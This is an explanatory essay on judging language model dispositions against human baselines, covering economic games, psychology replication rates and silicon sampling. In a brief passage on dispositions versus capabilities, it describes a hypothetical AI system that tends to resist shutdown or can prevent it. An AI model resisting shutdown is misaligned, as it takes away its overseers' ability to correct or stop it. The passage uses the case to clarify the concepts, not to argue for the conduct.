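# When human behavior is the wrong benchmark for judging AI dispositions

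## What it means to judge an AI by human behavior

Researchers who want to know how a language model tends to behave often borrow an experiment from psychology or economics. They give the model the instructions that human participants received and compare its answers with the published human results. They often treat a difference as evidence that the model's character is too selfish, too trusting, or too obedient, and a match as reassurance that it is like a person's. Researchers can learn a good deal from these comparisons, but such conclusions about character depend on assumptions that the comparisons do not test.

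The prisoner's dilemma shows the difficulty. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, yet both players do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through ten games of this general kind, mostly over ten rounds. Four of the games were versions of the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, cooperated 1.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. For comparison, Affonso gives a human figure of about 37%, from prisoner's dilemmas that people played only once.

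Cooperation rates alone can't show whether GPT-5 Nano or Claude Opus 4.6 is better aligned, in the sense of having the dispositions people want it to have, because the answer depends on the aim. The two are almost equally far from the human rate, since GPT-5 Nano is 35.5 points below it and Claude Opus 4.6 is 34.5 points above. If the aim were to resemble people, DeepSeek R1 (36.6%) and Ministral 14B (37.5%) would beat both. If the aim were to score the most points in a single round, GPT-5 Nano's habit of defecting would be correct. Someone who wants both players to do well would prefer Claude Opus 4.6, but not if the players were two sellers keeping their prices high, because they would be cooperating in the game's sense at their customers' expense.

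### Dispositions, baselines and benchmarks

A disposition is what a system tends to do in a class of situations, and a capability is what it is able to do. Many papers call dispositions "propensities"; *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) prefers "propensity" to "alignment" because it is less loaded. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, illustrate the distinction with shutdown. An AI system might tend to resist when a researcher tries to shut it down, but be unable to produce the commands that would work. Another might be able to prevent the shutdown when told to, but never try otherwise.

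The distinction changes what a score means. More capability generally helps, whereas too much of a disposition can do as much harm as too little. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put this into a formula. The standard model for a capability makes the probability of success rise along an S-shaped curve as ability θ passes the difficulty b of the task: P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and a sets the steepness. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

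P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band in which the task goes well, and A scales the peak to 1. One of their examples offers a sure $10, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance is worth the most on average ($15). A reckless chooser takes the 1% chance instead, and an overcautious one takes the $10. The width of the band also varies from task to task. A slight preference for red objects leads to the wrong choice between $100 in a red pot and $101 in a blue one, but does no harm if the blue pot holds $200. So knowing that a model has more or less of a tendency than people do is not enough to tell whether the tendency is a fault.

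A human baseline is a figure or distribution that describes how people behaved in a task and is used as a comparison for a model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) sets out how to collect one for tests of capability: people should do the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions, response format and tools, and the sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. The rate at which a model does something is hard to interpret without a comparison, and human behavior is one possible comparison. Summerfield and colleagues criticize studies of AI deception whose main result is that models sometimes fall short of perfect behavior, because random variation alone would produce some lapses.

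It also matters whether the model being compared is a base model or a post-trained one. A base model has learned only to predict text. A post-trained model, the kind most people use, has been trained further on instructions and human preferences. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, call post-trained models "aligned", as do several other papers. But knowing that a model was post-trained doesn't establish that it has the dispositions people want.

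That paper's title relies on a distinction that recurs throughout this subject. A descriptive benchmark is a standard based on what people do, such as the 37%, while a normative benchmark is based on what an agent ought to do according to a theory, a law, an ethical principle or a written specification.

In games, the normative benchmark researchers use most is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect. If they know there will be exactly ten rounds, the equilibrium is still for both to defect in every round. In round ten there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. That leaves nothing to protect in round nine, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, continues back to round one. A Nash equilibrium is stable,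 but it is not necessarily good for the players, or the wisest choice against opponents who are not playing it.

### The standard tasks

Besides the prisoner's dilemma, a few experiments come up often. Bin Tareaf (2026) collected published human figures for several of them in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, which is the source of the averages for the first four games below.

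- In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other takes what is given. A dictator who cared only about money would give nothing. People give 28% on average.
- The ultimatum game adds a right of refusal. A proposer offers a split, and if the responder rejects it both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people reject about 16% of offers, and proposers offer 40% on average.
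- In the trust game, an investor sends some of their money to a second player, the experimenter triples it on the way, and the second player returns as much or as little as they like. Purely selfish players would return nothing and therefore send nothing. People send about half and return about 37% of what they could.
- In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pool, which the experimenter enlarges and shares out equally. In Bin Tareaf's version each point contributed pays 0.4 points to each of four members, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the group as a whole gains. The Nash equilibrium is to contribute nothing; people start near half of their endowment and give less as the rounds go on.
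- In the number-guessing "beauty contest", players pick a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the average is 50 the best answer is 33, if everyone reasons that far it is 22, and the reasoning ends only at 0, the Nash equilibrium. People guess around 37 in the first round, according to Affonso, so among them a player who names 25 will usually beat one who names 0.
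- In the die-roll cheating task, a participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, and higher numbers earn more. The experimenter cannot catch any single liar but can see when a group reports too many sixes. In a similar reporting task, *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) counts a false report of 6 as full cheating, which 21.8% of participants did, while another 26.5% exaggerated by less.

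(The number 37 turns up in three of these games by coincidence.)

The direction in which models differ from people varies across these tasks. In the literature that *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews, models split money more fairly than people and cooperate more often, which puts them further from selfish equilibrium play than people are. In beauty contests, they choose closer to the equilibrium than people do. Neither "more human" nor "less human" seems to summarize both results.

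### From a gap to a verdict

Write m for the model's rate and h for the human rate. The comparison yields a gap, g = m − h. A verdict on the model needs another number, the desired rate t, and the distance m − t. Since

m − t = (m − h) + (h − t),

the gap equals the verdict only if the human rate is the desired rate, and only if m and h are sound measures of the same thing. Anyone who moves from the gap to the verdict is therefore relying on four premises.

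1. The human figure is right. The 37% comes from Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, a meta-study of 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants, and Mengel's main finding is that cooperation varies with the payoffs. In one-shot games the risk of cooperating alone best explains the variation; in games with a fixed number of rounds it is the temptation to defect against a cooperator. A one-shot average is thus a doubtful yardstick for models that mostly played ten rounds. Bin Tareaf takes a range of rates from the same meta-study, which seems wiser than a single point. Plain copying errors happen as well: Bin Tareaf had to correct two wrongly transcribed values in the human baseline for another game.

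2. The task measures the same trait in both. A person who defects may be greedy or afraid of being cheated. A model's choice can depend on things that have nothing to do with either. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order in which the instructions list the two actions, and changed nothing else, one of twelve models lost 58 points of cooperation, far more than either gap in Affonso's contrast. Whatever that model's original score measured, it was not simply willingness to cooperate. Contamination, the presence of a test or of writing about it in a model's training data, raises a similar worry, since a model may reproduce the known result of a famous experiment without responding to the incentives in front of it.

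3. The stakes and roles are comparable. Participants in these experiments usually play for money that they keep. A model keeps nothing, and in use it often acts for a principal, the person or organization on whose behalf it makes the choice. The opponent matters too. In Affonso's study GPT-5 Nano played against other models as well as fixed strategies, while Claude Opus 4.6 met only fixed strategies, so even the two models were not in the same situation. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares games of 100 rounds with a fixed partner and with changing partners. People cooperated more when the partner stayed the same, and the models slightly less, so the size of the gap depended on which arrangement the researcher picked.

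4. The human level is the desired level. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom how socially appropriate each of eleven ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game would be. About half of them judged a human dictator, and the others judged a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Both groups rated the equal split highest. Yet people in the dictator's seat give 28% on average, so a model that matched human behavior would fall well short of the human norm. The role made a difference as well: eight of the eleven splits, the equal one included, got lower ratings when the model made them.

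Any one of these premises can be false while the others are true. Even a perfect measurement of what people do on a perfectly matched task wouldn't establish whether a model should do the same.

### Three uses of a human comparison

Not every comparison needs all four premises, because researchers compare models with people for different purposes.

Some people want to use a set of model responses, called a silicon sample, in place of a sample of human participants. Here the human level is the desired level by definition, and any gap is an error. The errors can be serious. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that models produce statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in human samples, depending on the model.

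Others want to find out how a model works or what it will do next. In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) point out that both agreement with human findings and departure from them are informative for this purpose. The human result serves as a reference point, so nobody has to assume that people are right. A large gap between the model's result and the human one shows where to look more closely.

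Of these purposes, only judging whether a model acts well requires an argument that the human level is worth matching, and that argument has to come from outside the experiment.

The same gap can therefore be a problem for one purpose and desirable for another. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a scenario from an earlier study in which an insurance employee learns that colleagues have misled customers and either reports them or keeps quiet. Of the 201 human participants who explained the employee's conduct in their own words, between 8.5% and 16.3%, depending on the version, mentioned a wish to harm, get back at or embarrass the colleagues. Google's Gemma 4 12B named such a motive in at most 1% of its answers. The model fails as a substitute for human participants because it misses a suspicion that a fair number of people have.

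The same gap gives researchers who study the model itself a starting point for investigation. In a related scenario about a physician who reports a colleague's false billing, Wu and Shi compared the model's ratings of the physician's motives with readings of its internal activity. The low ratings for malice matched a weak internal signal, so there was apparently no harsher assessment behind the ratings.

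Suppose a company wants the model to help assess reports of misconduct. Wu and Shi's scenario gives no evidence of spite, and when they added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the model named a hostile motive in 55% to 93% of its answers. We would want roughly this from a fair investigator, who should not assume malice without evidence but should recognize it when the evidence appears. By that standard, the model arguably does better than the people who suspected malice unprompted.

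The model's ratings of good motives are less reassuring. It rated the physician's sense of duty higher than it rated duty in texts that explicitly say a person acted from duty. This looks like a fault regardless of how people would have answered, so finding it didn't require a human baseline.

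## How reliable the human figure is

A human baseline is an estimate from a particular group of people, and often a poor one. AI researchers borrow two kinds of figure from human experiments. A level describes how people behave in one situation, such as the 28% of the money they give away in dictator games. An effect describes how much their behavior changes when the experimenter changes one thing, such as the wording of a question. Claims that a model shares a human bias usually rest on effects. Psychologists and economists have spent more than a decade checking published effects by replication, which means rerunning the experiments on new participants.

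To compare effects across experiments, researchers convert them to a standard scale. Cohen's d is the difference between the average answers in two conditions divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. If one wording raises the average rating by half a standard deviation, d is 0.50. Some projects instead use the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1.

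### Repeating published experiments

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals, using the original materials when available. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result (one that chance would produce less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect), but only 36% of the replications did. The average effect size, measured as a correlation (r), fell from 0.403 to 0.197.

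Later projects found higher success rates, but the effects still shrank. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) tested 28 psychological findings on 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 experiments first run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They also collected figures from two earlier projects, one on laboratory experiments in economics and one on social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*.

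The largest recent replication effort is SCORE, a program funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. As part of it, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018.

| Project | What it repeated | Significant in the original direction | Replicated effect as a share of the original |
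|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 100 psychology studies | 36% | 49% |
| Economics project | Laboratory experiments | 61% | 59% |
| *Nature* and *Science* project | 21 social science experiments | 62% | 54% |
| Klein and colleagues | 28 psychology findings | 54% | 25% (medians) |
| Holzmeister and colleagues | 26 online experiments | 54% | 45% |
| Tyner and colleagues | 164 papers from 54 journals | 49% | about 40% (medians) |

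These rates don't generalize to all of social science, because each project chose its studies differently. Holzmeister and colleagues, for example, had researchers bet on which of 41 experiments would replicate, then repeated the twelve judged most likely to replicate, the twelve judged least likely, and two chosen at random. Ten of the twelve most likely experiments replicated, compared with four of the twelve least likely.

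Being famous doesn't seem to make a finding reliable either, which matters because AI researchers tend to borrow famous experiments. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports on replications of classic findings in social psychology and decision making, half of which have more than a thousand citations. Sixteen of the 28 replications (57%) succeeded, while researchers betting on the outcomes had expected 70% to succeed.

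### Why published effects are too large

Published effects can be too large even if nobody has made a mistake. Suppose the true effect is d = 0.25 and many teams test it, each with 50 people per condition. Chance typically moves an estimate up or down by about 0.2, and an estimate has to reach about 0.4 to be significant. Roughly a quarter of the teams get a significant result, and their estimates average about 0.5. If journals publish only those, readers will see an effect about twice its true size. Journals do seem to filter this way. Tyner and colleagues listed every outcome in 200 papers, and 89.6% of the 3,066 were significant.

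Suppose a paper reports a human bias of d = 0.50, and an AI researcher runs the same experiment on a model and also gets 0.50. Because replicated effects average about half their published size, a better guess for people is around 0.25, which would make the model twice as biased as people rather than equally biased. By the same estimate, a model that scored 0.25 would be typical, although the published figure would make it look half as biased as people.

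Even 0.25 is an average of two very different possibilities. In the online experiments that Holzmeister and colleagues repeated, effects that replicated kept about 70% of their original size, and effects that failed to replicate kept about 3%. So the human bias in this example is probably close to either 0.35 or zero. If it's 0.35, the model exaggerates a real human tendency by about 40%. If it's zero, people don't have this bias, and it's wrong to call the model's bias "human-like".

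The replication rate also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest comes from pooling the old and new data, which counts the original result as evidence for itself. The lowest comes from checking whether the original effect size falls within the replication's 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the new data. This test is demanding because a large replication has a narrow interval. But a claim that a model is *as biased as* people requires the size of the human effect to be right, so this criterion seems more relevant than the one behind the usual 49%.

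The choice of analysis also adds uncertainty. In another part of SCORE, at least five analysts per paper reanalyzed the original data from 100 papers, each making their own reasonable choices. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 34% of the reanalyses produced an effect size (Cohen's d) within 0.05 of the original, though 74% led to the same conclusion as the original paper.

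A single published effect is therefore a poor basis for a precise comparison, and a large replication, where one exists, is usually a better baseline. A failed replication doesn't necessarily mean the published effect is wrong, since it can miss a real effect by chance or differ from the original study in some way that matters.

### A three-way comparison with GPT-3.5

In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) used 14 of the 28 experiments that Klein and colleagues had repeated, leaving out those that a text-only model couldn't take. They ran each one about 1,000 times on a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in 2022. Its answers are weak evidence about current models, but the design is still instructive because it compares a model with both the original result and the replication.

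They could analyze eight of the experiments as planned. The figures below are Cohen's d, except those marked q, which measure the difference between two correlations. A minus sign means the effect ran opposite to the original claim.

| Claimed effect | Original | Klein and colleagues | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading that nature is orderly makes people keener to pursue goals | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
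| Calling people "consumers" lowers trust | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| People prone to disgust are likelier to see encouragement of gay kissing as intentional | 0.70 (q) | −0.02 | −0.58 |
| People think others would handle a traffic ticket as they would | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.27 |
| An unprepared student seems likelier to be called on | 0.39 | 0.18 | −2.49 |
| An expensive scarf seems a more generous gift than a cheap coat | 0.69 | 0.78 | 9.25 |
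| Asking about a relationship first ties life satisfaction more closely to it | 0.48 (q) | −0.07 (q) | 0.06 (q) |
| A parent with strong good and bad points is likelier both to win and to be denied custody | 0.35 | −0.13 | 2.11 |

The model reproduced three of the eight original findings (37.5%) and agreed with three of the eight replication findings, though not the same three. The human replications confirmed four of the eight originals (50%). With so few experiments, the difference between the model's rate and the human rate is one study.

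The effect sizes are more informative than the count. In the "consumers" experiment, the model's effect (0.11) is almost identical to the human replication's (0.12), but the experiment counts as a failure because the model's effect narrowly missed significance. The scarf and coat experiment counts as a success even though the model's effect is about twelve times the human one. A researcher who reported only which effects were significant would have concluded that the model resembled people in the scarf and coat experiment but not in the "consumers" experiment.

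The 9.25 is also hard to interpret because d divides the difference between average ratings by the spread of the ratings, and the model's answers barely varied. Suppose changing the wording moves the average rating by one point. If the standard deviation is 1.25, d is 0.8, and if it is 0.1, d is 10. The average moves equally far in both cases, so a large d may only mean that the model's answers vary little.

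### The "correct answer" effect

In the other six experiments, the planned analysis was impossible because at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question, as if it had a right answer. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect.

One of these experiments offers a choice between $50 and a kiss from a favorite movie star. In the original study, which had 20 people in each condition, 35% chose the kiss when they were sure to get what they picked, and 70% chose it when they had only a 1% chance of getting it. When Klein and colleagues put the question to more than 7,000 people, the figures were 51% and 47%. GPT-3.5 chose the kiss every time in both conditions, which matches neither human sample. Compared with the original study alone, it would have seemed to lack a human tendency that the larger study did not find.

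Some of the uniform answers depended on the order of the options. When the political options ran from liberal to conservative, 99.6% of runs chose "strongly conservative". When Park and colleagues reversed the list, 99.3% chose "strongly liberal", which was again the last option. Three of the nine uniform answers they tested this way did not hold when the order changed.

Other uniform answers were stable. In nearly every run, the model answered that it was wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people, whichever option came first. It gave the same answer in all 982 runs when each run was assigned a random identity, with an age, race, religion and level of education. Among people, 11% of the original sample and 17% of the replication sample found the push permissible. Runs of one model evidently do not vary as people do, even when the prompt describes a different person each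 time.

### When people change

The custody experiment is the only one where GPT-3.5 matched the original paper and not the replication. Participants imagine serving on a jury that must give one parent sole custody of a child. One parent is average in every respect. The other has strong advantages, such as a very close relationship with the child, and clear drawbacks, such as a lot of work travel. Some participants say who should get custody, and others say who should be denied it. If these were two ways of asking the same question, a parent's share of the awards and share of the denials would add up to 100%. In Eldar Shafir's 1993 study, they added up to 119% for the second parent. He argued that people look for advantages when choosing and for drawbacks when rejecting, and this parent has more of both.

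Klein and colleagues found a slight effect in the opposite direction, but this may be because the parents' attributes had changed their meaning since the original study. In *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, Shafir and Cheek (2024) asked people to rate each attribute and found that several had shifted. "Average working hours", once neutral, now counted clearly in a parent's favor, so the parent meant to seem average no longer did. With attributes that suited current attitudes, the effect came back. The two shares added up to 128% in one new version and 119% in another, each with more than 550 participants. The original result may therefore not have been a fluke, and GPT-3.5 may not have picked up a false belief from the psychology literature.

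Shafir was defending his own finding, and he and Cheek chose the new attributes with the effect in mind. Still, they preregistered the studies, and they agree that the original wording no longer produces the effect. If they are right, both human figures were accurate for their time, and the model's answers matched those of people in 1993. That could happen with any model trained on decades of text. It's also possible that GPT-3.5 had learned the published result, or that the match was a coincidence, since GPT-3.5's effect was six times the size of the original.

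### Can models tell which findings are real?

If models absorbed the errors of the psychology literature, we'd expect them to reproduce published effects whether or not those effects hold up in people. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tested this with 14 of the experiments from Klein and colleagues, nine of which had replicated in people and five of which had not. They ran GPT-4o and three small open models at several temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. The model gives each possible next word or word fragment a score z, and chooses it with probability

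p = e^(z/T) / (the sum of e^(z/T) over all the options)

At a temperature T near zero the top-scoring option nearly always wins, and higher temperatures give the others more of a chance.

In nine of the fifteen combinations of model and temperature, the model reproduced none of the effects that had failed in people. This is encouraging, but a model can also avoid false effects by reproducing hardly any effects. At the lowest temperature, for example, Llama 3 8B reproduced only one of the eight usable effects that had held up in people. Saynova and colleagues also counted answers too uniform to analyze as a failure to reproduce, so a model could get credit for rejecting a false effect by giving the same answer every time.

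Mistral 7B at a temperature of 1.0 is better evidence. Going by its scores, it reproduced five of seven real effects and only one of four failed ones. But GPT-4o at the same temperature reproduced two of six real effects and three of the four failed ones. Low temperatures also inflated the effect sizes, in one case to 21.6, for the same reason that GPT-3.5 reached 9.25.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* covers a much larger set of experiments and suggests the opposite, with false positive rates of up to 83% for some models. But its human results came mostly from original studies rather than large replications, so some of the supposedly false effects may be real ones that the human samples were too small to detect. Together, the studies don't support using a model's answer to check whether a human finding is real.

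Researchers have also tried to predict replication from information about a study, which would help anyone who has to choose an untested baseline. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) used statistical models to predict about 70% of outcomes correctly. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report that the automated systems built for SCORE could not tell replicable claims from the rest. Human forecasters in the same program were right 76% to 78% of the time.

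The Center for Open Science's *Predicting replicability challenge round 3 results* reports better results from a public contest that began in 2025. Teams built automated systems to estimate each claim's probability of replicating, and the organizers scored them by average squared error. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and lower is better. None of the ten teams beat 0.25 in the first round, all fifteen did in the second, and eight of fifteen did in the third. In that round, 61% of the claims the systems rated most likely to replicate did so, compared with 29% of those rated least likely. Such ratings are useful for deciding which baselines to distrust, but they don't show what the correct human figure is.

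### Which people?

A baseline that is accurate for the people who took part can be wrong for everyone else, but the findings of Klein and colleagues are fairly reassuring. Effects differed little between samples from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies and samples from elsewhere, and little between laboratory and online participants. The size of an effect depended more on which effect it was than on who took part. This is partly because many of the effects were close to zero everywhere, so they had little room to vary. The effects that did differ across samples were mostly the large ones.

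Two populations can respond equally to a change in wording and still start from very different levels. The best-known evidence comes from the ultimatum game, which Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001) had people play in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. A model that offered the usual baseline of about 40% would be generous by Machiguenga standards and stingy by Lamaleran ones.

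A model's answers also resemble those of some populations more than others. Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, compared GPT's answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in dozens of countries. The further a country was from the United States culturally, the less its people's answers resembled the model's, with a correlation of about −0.70. A model that seems human-like in a study with American participants may therefore resemble Americans more than people in general.

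Many baselines come from students or from paid online panels. Students tend to give less in dictator games than older adults do, so a model looks more generous when compared with students. The usual worry about online panels is careless or fake participants. Holzmeister and colleagues excluded 29% of the people who accepted their tasks because their internet addresses failed a quality check. With that screening, they found that online experiments replicated about as well as laboratory ones, but they warn that such checks may not catch participants who answer with a language model. If enough participants do that, new human baselines will increasingly resemble the behavior of the models being compared with them.

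### What an average hides

Even a sound average from the right population may describe hardly anyone in it. In Engel's 2011 meta-study of dictator games, people gave away 28% on average, but 36% gave nothing, about 17% gave exactly half, and about 5% gave everything. A model that always gives 28% therefore matches the average but behaves like few people, while one that always gives nothing behaves like more than a third of them despite missing the average by 28 points.

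The mix of types also affects how contributions change over later rounds. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked participants in a public goods game how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. About half gave more when the others gave more, and about 30% gave nothing whatever the others did. A group's average can start fairly high and then decline, as the first type gives less in response to the second. A model that contributes the human average in round one could then behave like either type or neither, so the round-one figure doesn't show whether it will stay close to human behavior.

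For models, an average can mislead in another way. When Park and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 a political question, its answer depended on the order of the options. Survey researchers often randomize the order so that such effects cancel out. If Park and colleagues had done this, about half the runs would have come out strongly conservative and half strongly liberal, and the average would have fallen in the middle of the scale. The model would have looked like a political moderate, although almost none of its runs chose a moderate answer.

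## How closely models reproduce human behavior, and what training changes

Even when the human figure is sound, how closely a model matches it depends on the measure. Models do best on the direction of an effect. A model can react to a change in wording in the same direction as people do, but far more strongly. It can also match the average answer but miss the disagreement behind it, and a simulated group can resemble a real one overall while many of the individual answers are wrong. Post-training accounts for some of the remaining difference, and part of that difference is probably deliberate.

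### Early silicon samples

In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 short descriptions of people's backgrounds and had it answer questions from a long-running American election survey. Its answers resembled the real ones in aggregate, and Argyle's team called the method silicon sampling. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* that the team compared overall patterns and did not check whether each simulated person's answer was right. In economics, Filippas, Horton and Manning call simulated participants *homo silicus*, after *homo economicus*, the calculating, self-interested person of economic theory.

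Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, used language models to simulate participants in experiments, changing the names in the prompt to create different people. In the ultimatum game prompt, Mr. Wagner offered Ms. Huang $4 out of $10, and the model completed a sentence about her decision. With the largest of five GPT models, acceptance rose with the offer much as it does among people, while smaller models accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer. In the largest model's simulations, men accepted a $2 offer from a woman 60% of the time, while women accepted one from a man 20% of the time. Results from human studies conflict on whether men and women differ at all in this game.

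They also simulated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter orders the participant to give another person (an actor) stronger and stronger electric shocks. Of 100 simulated participants, 75 continued to the last shock, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40.

In the last experiment, some models gave estimates that were too accurate to resemble people's. When a crowd estimates a quantity, the median is often close to the truth, although most individual estimates are far off. With ChatGPT, GPT-4 and one other newer model, the median was exactly right on all five questions from an earlier human study, and the middle half of the estimates did not vary at all. Most simulated participants correctly gave the melting point of aluminum as 660 degrees Celsius. Aher and colleagues call this the "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suspect that training models to be truthful caused it.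 Such a model would be a poor way to find out what students get wrong, even though it would be a good source of facts.

### Direction and size

Cui and colleagues have since run dozens of published psychology experiments on GPT-4, as summarized in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026). The model reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, which are the average changes a treatment causes. It reproduced only 46% to 63% of the interactions, which are differences in those changes between groups or conditions, as when a message persuades young people more than old ones. GPT-4's effects were often larger than the human ones, and some were significant where people had shown no effect.

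A rate of 73% to 81% is higher than in the large replication projects with human participants, which reproduced between 36% and 62% of published effects. Those projects repeated different experiments, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. But a model that reproduces more published effects than people do is not obviously more human.

In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by scoring models only on findings that later human studies support. Their benchmark, HumanStudy-Bench, has 45 such findings from 12 studies, including the ultimatum, trust and beauty-contest games. They ran it on ten models, with 6,588 simulated participants for each combination of model and prompting style.

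They use one score for direction and another for size. For direction, they convert the human evidence on each test into three probabilities: that the effect is positive (h₊), negative (h₋) or absent (h₀). They do the same for the model's answers (a₊, a₋, a₀). The score is then the probability that the two agree, treating them as independent:

PAS = h₊a₊ + h₋a₋ + h₀a₀

Suppose the human data make a positive effect 95% likely and no effect 5% likely. If the model's data make them 90% and 10% likely, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. If the model's data instead make a *negative* effect 90% likely, with no effect still 10% likely, the score falls to 0.005.

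The best overall score was an average of 0.59, from GPT-5 Nano. Many individual scores were far from this average, with 25% above 0.9 and 31% below 0.1. In half of the cases where people showed an effect, the models showed no effect or the opposite one. In a well-known framing problem, for instance, people prefer a sure option when the wording stresses gains and a gamble when it stresses losses, but the models often preferred the sure option under both wordings.

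Better prompting helped little. Telling a model to act as a human participant brought no clear improvement. Adding demographic details raised the average score by 0.034. Adding a life story as well made almost no difference on average, because it helped with some hypotheses and hurt with others.

A model that gets the direction of some effects wrong might still tell strong effects from weak ones. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments, and the predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. The correlation stayed high for experiments that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorized results can't explain it. But Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology, commenting on the version that later appeared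 in *Nature*, notes that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones.

Both results can hold at once because a correlation ignores scale. Liu, Shang and colleagues' score for size does not ignore it. In its simplest form it is

ECS = 1 − MSE/V

where MSE is the average squared difference between the model's effect sizes and the human ones, and V is what that average would be if the two sets kept their means and spreads but had nothing to do with each other. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than unrelated numbers. Suppose three human effects are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a model doubles each of them. The correlation is a perfect 1, but MSE is 0.187 and V is 0.293, so ECS is only 0.36.

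No model in their tests reached even that, and the best score was 0.29. Among effects that were in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the published human size.

Some of this may be due to the human figures used for comparison. Liu, Shang and colleagues used later studies to choose the hypotheses, but they compared the models' effect sizes with those from the original studies. People offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, but the difference was d = 1.58 in the original study and only about 0.40 in two of the three later sources. A model that matched the later figure would lose points. However, inflated baselines would make the models' effects look too small, and they were more often too large.

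Hoq and Weninger's own experiment shows how much the choice of model matters. They had 522 people rate the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, some of them with an AI-generated credibility label beside each headline. They then gave three models the same headlines and a description of each participant. The label affected ratings in all three models, but the size of the effect varied. Among people, it raised ratings slightly and explained about 0.3% of the variation, compared with about 0.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 16.8% for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model from Meta. People also rated headlines from their own political side about 0.50 points higher than headlines from the other side. The gap was 0.43 points for GPT-5.2 and almost nothing for Llama. This is only one experiment, but GPT-5.2, the newest and largest of the three models, came close to people in both the direction and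 size of these effects.

### Individual answers

A silicon sample can get the totals right and still assign the answers to the wrong people. Ku and colleagues tested this with a 2024 election survey from Taiwan. They gave three models five demographic facts about each respondent, that person's answers to 28 questions, and the percentages for the population as a whole. The models then predicted the person's answers to 14 other questions.

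The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B, was right 52.1% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer, regardless of the individual, would have been right 46.6% of the time. A random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, reached 58.3% after training on about 960 other respondents. Qwen's result is respectable given that it had no such examples, but it is only 5.5 points better than guessing the most common answer.

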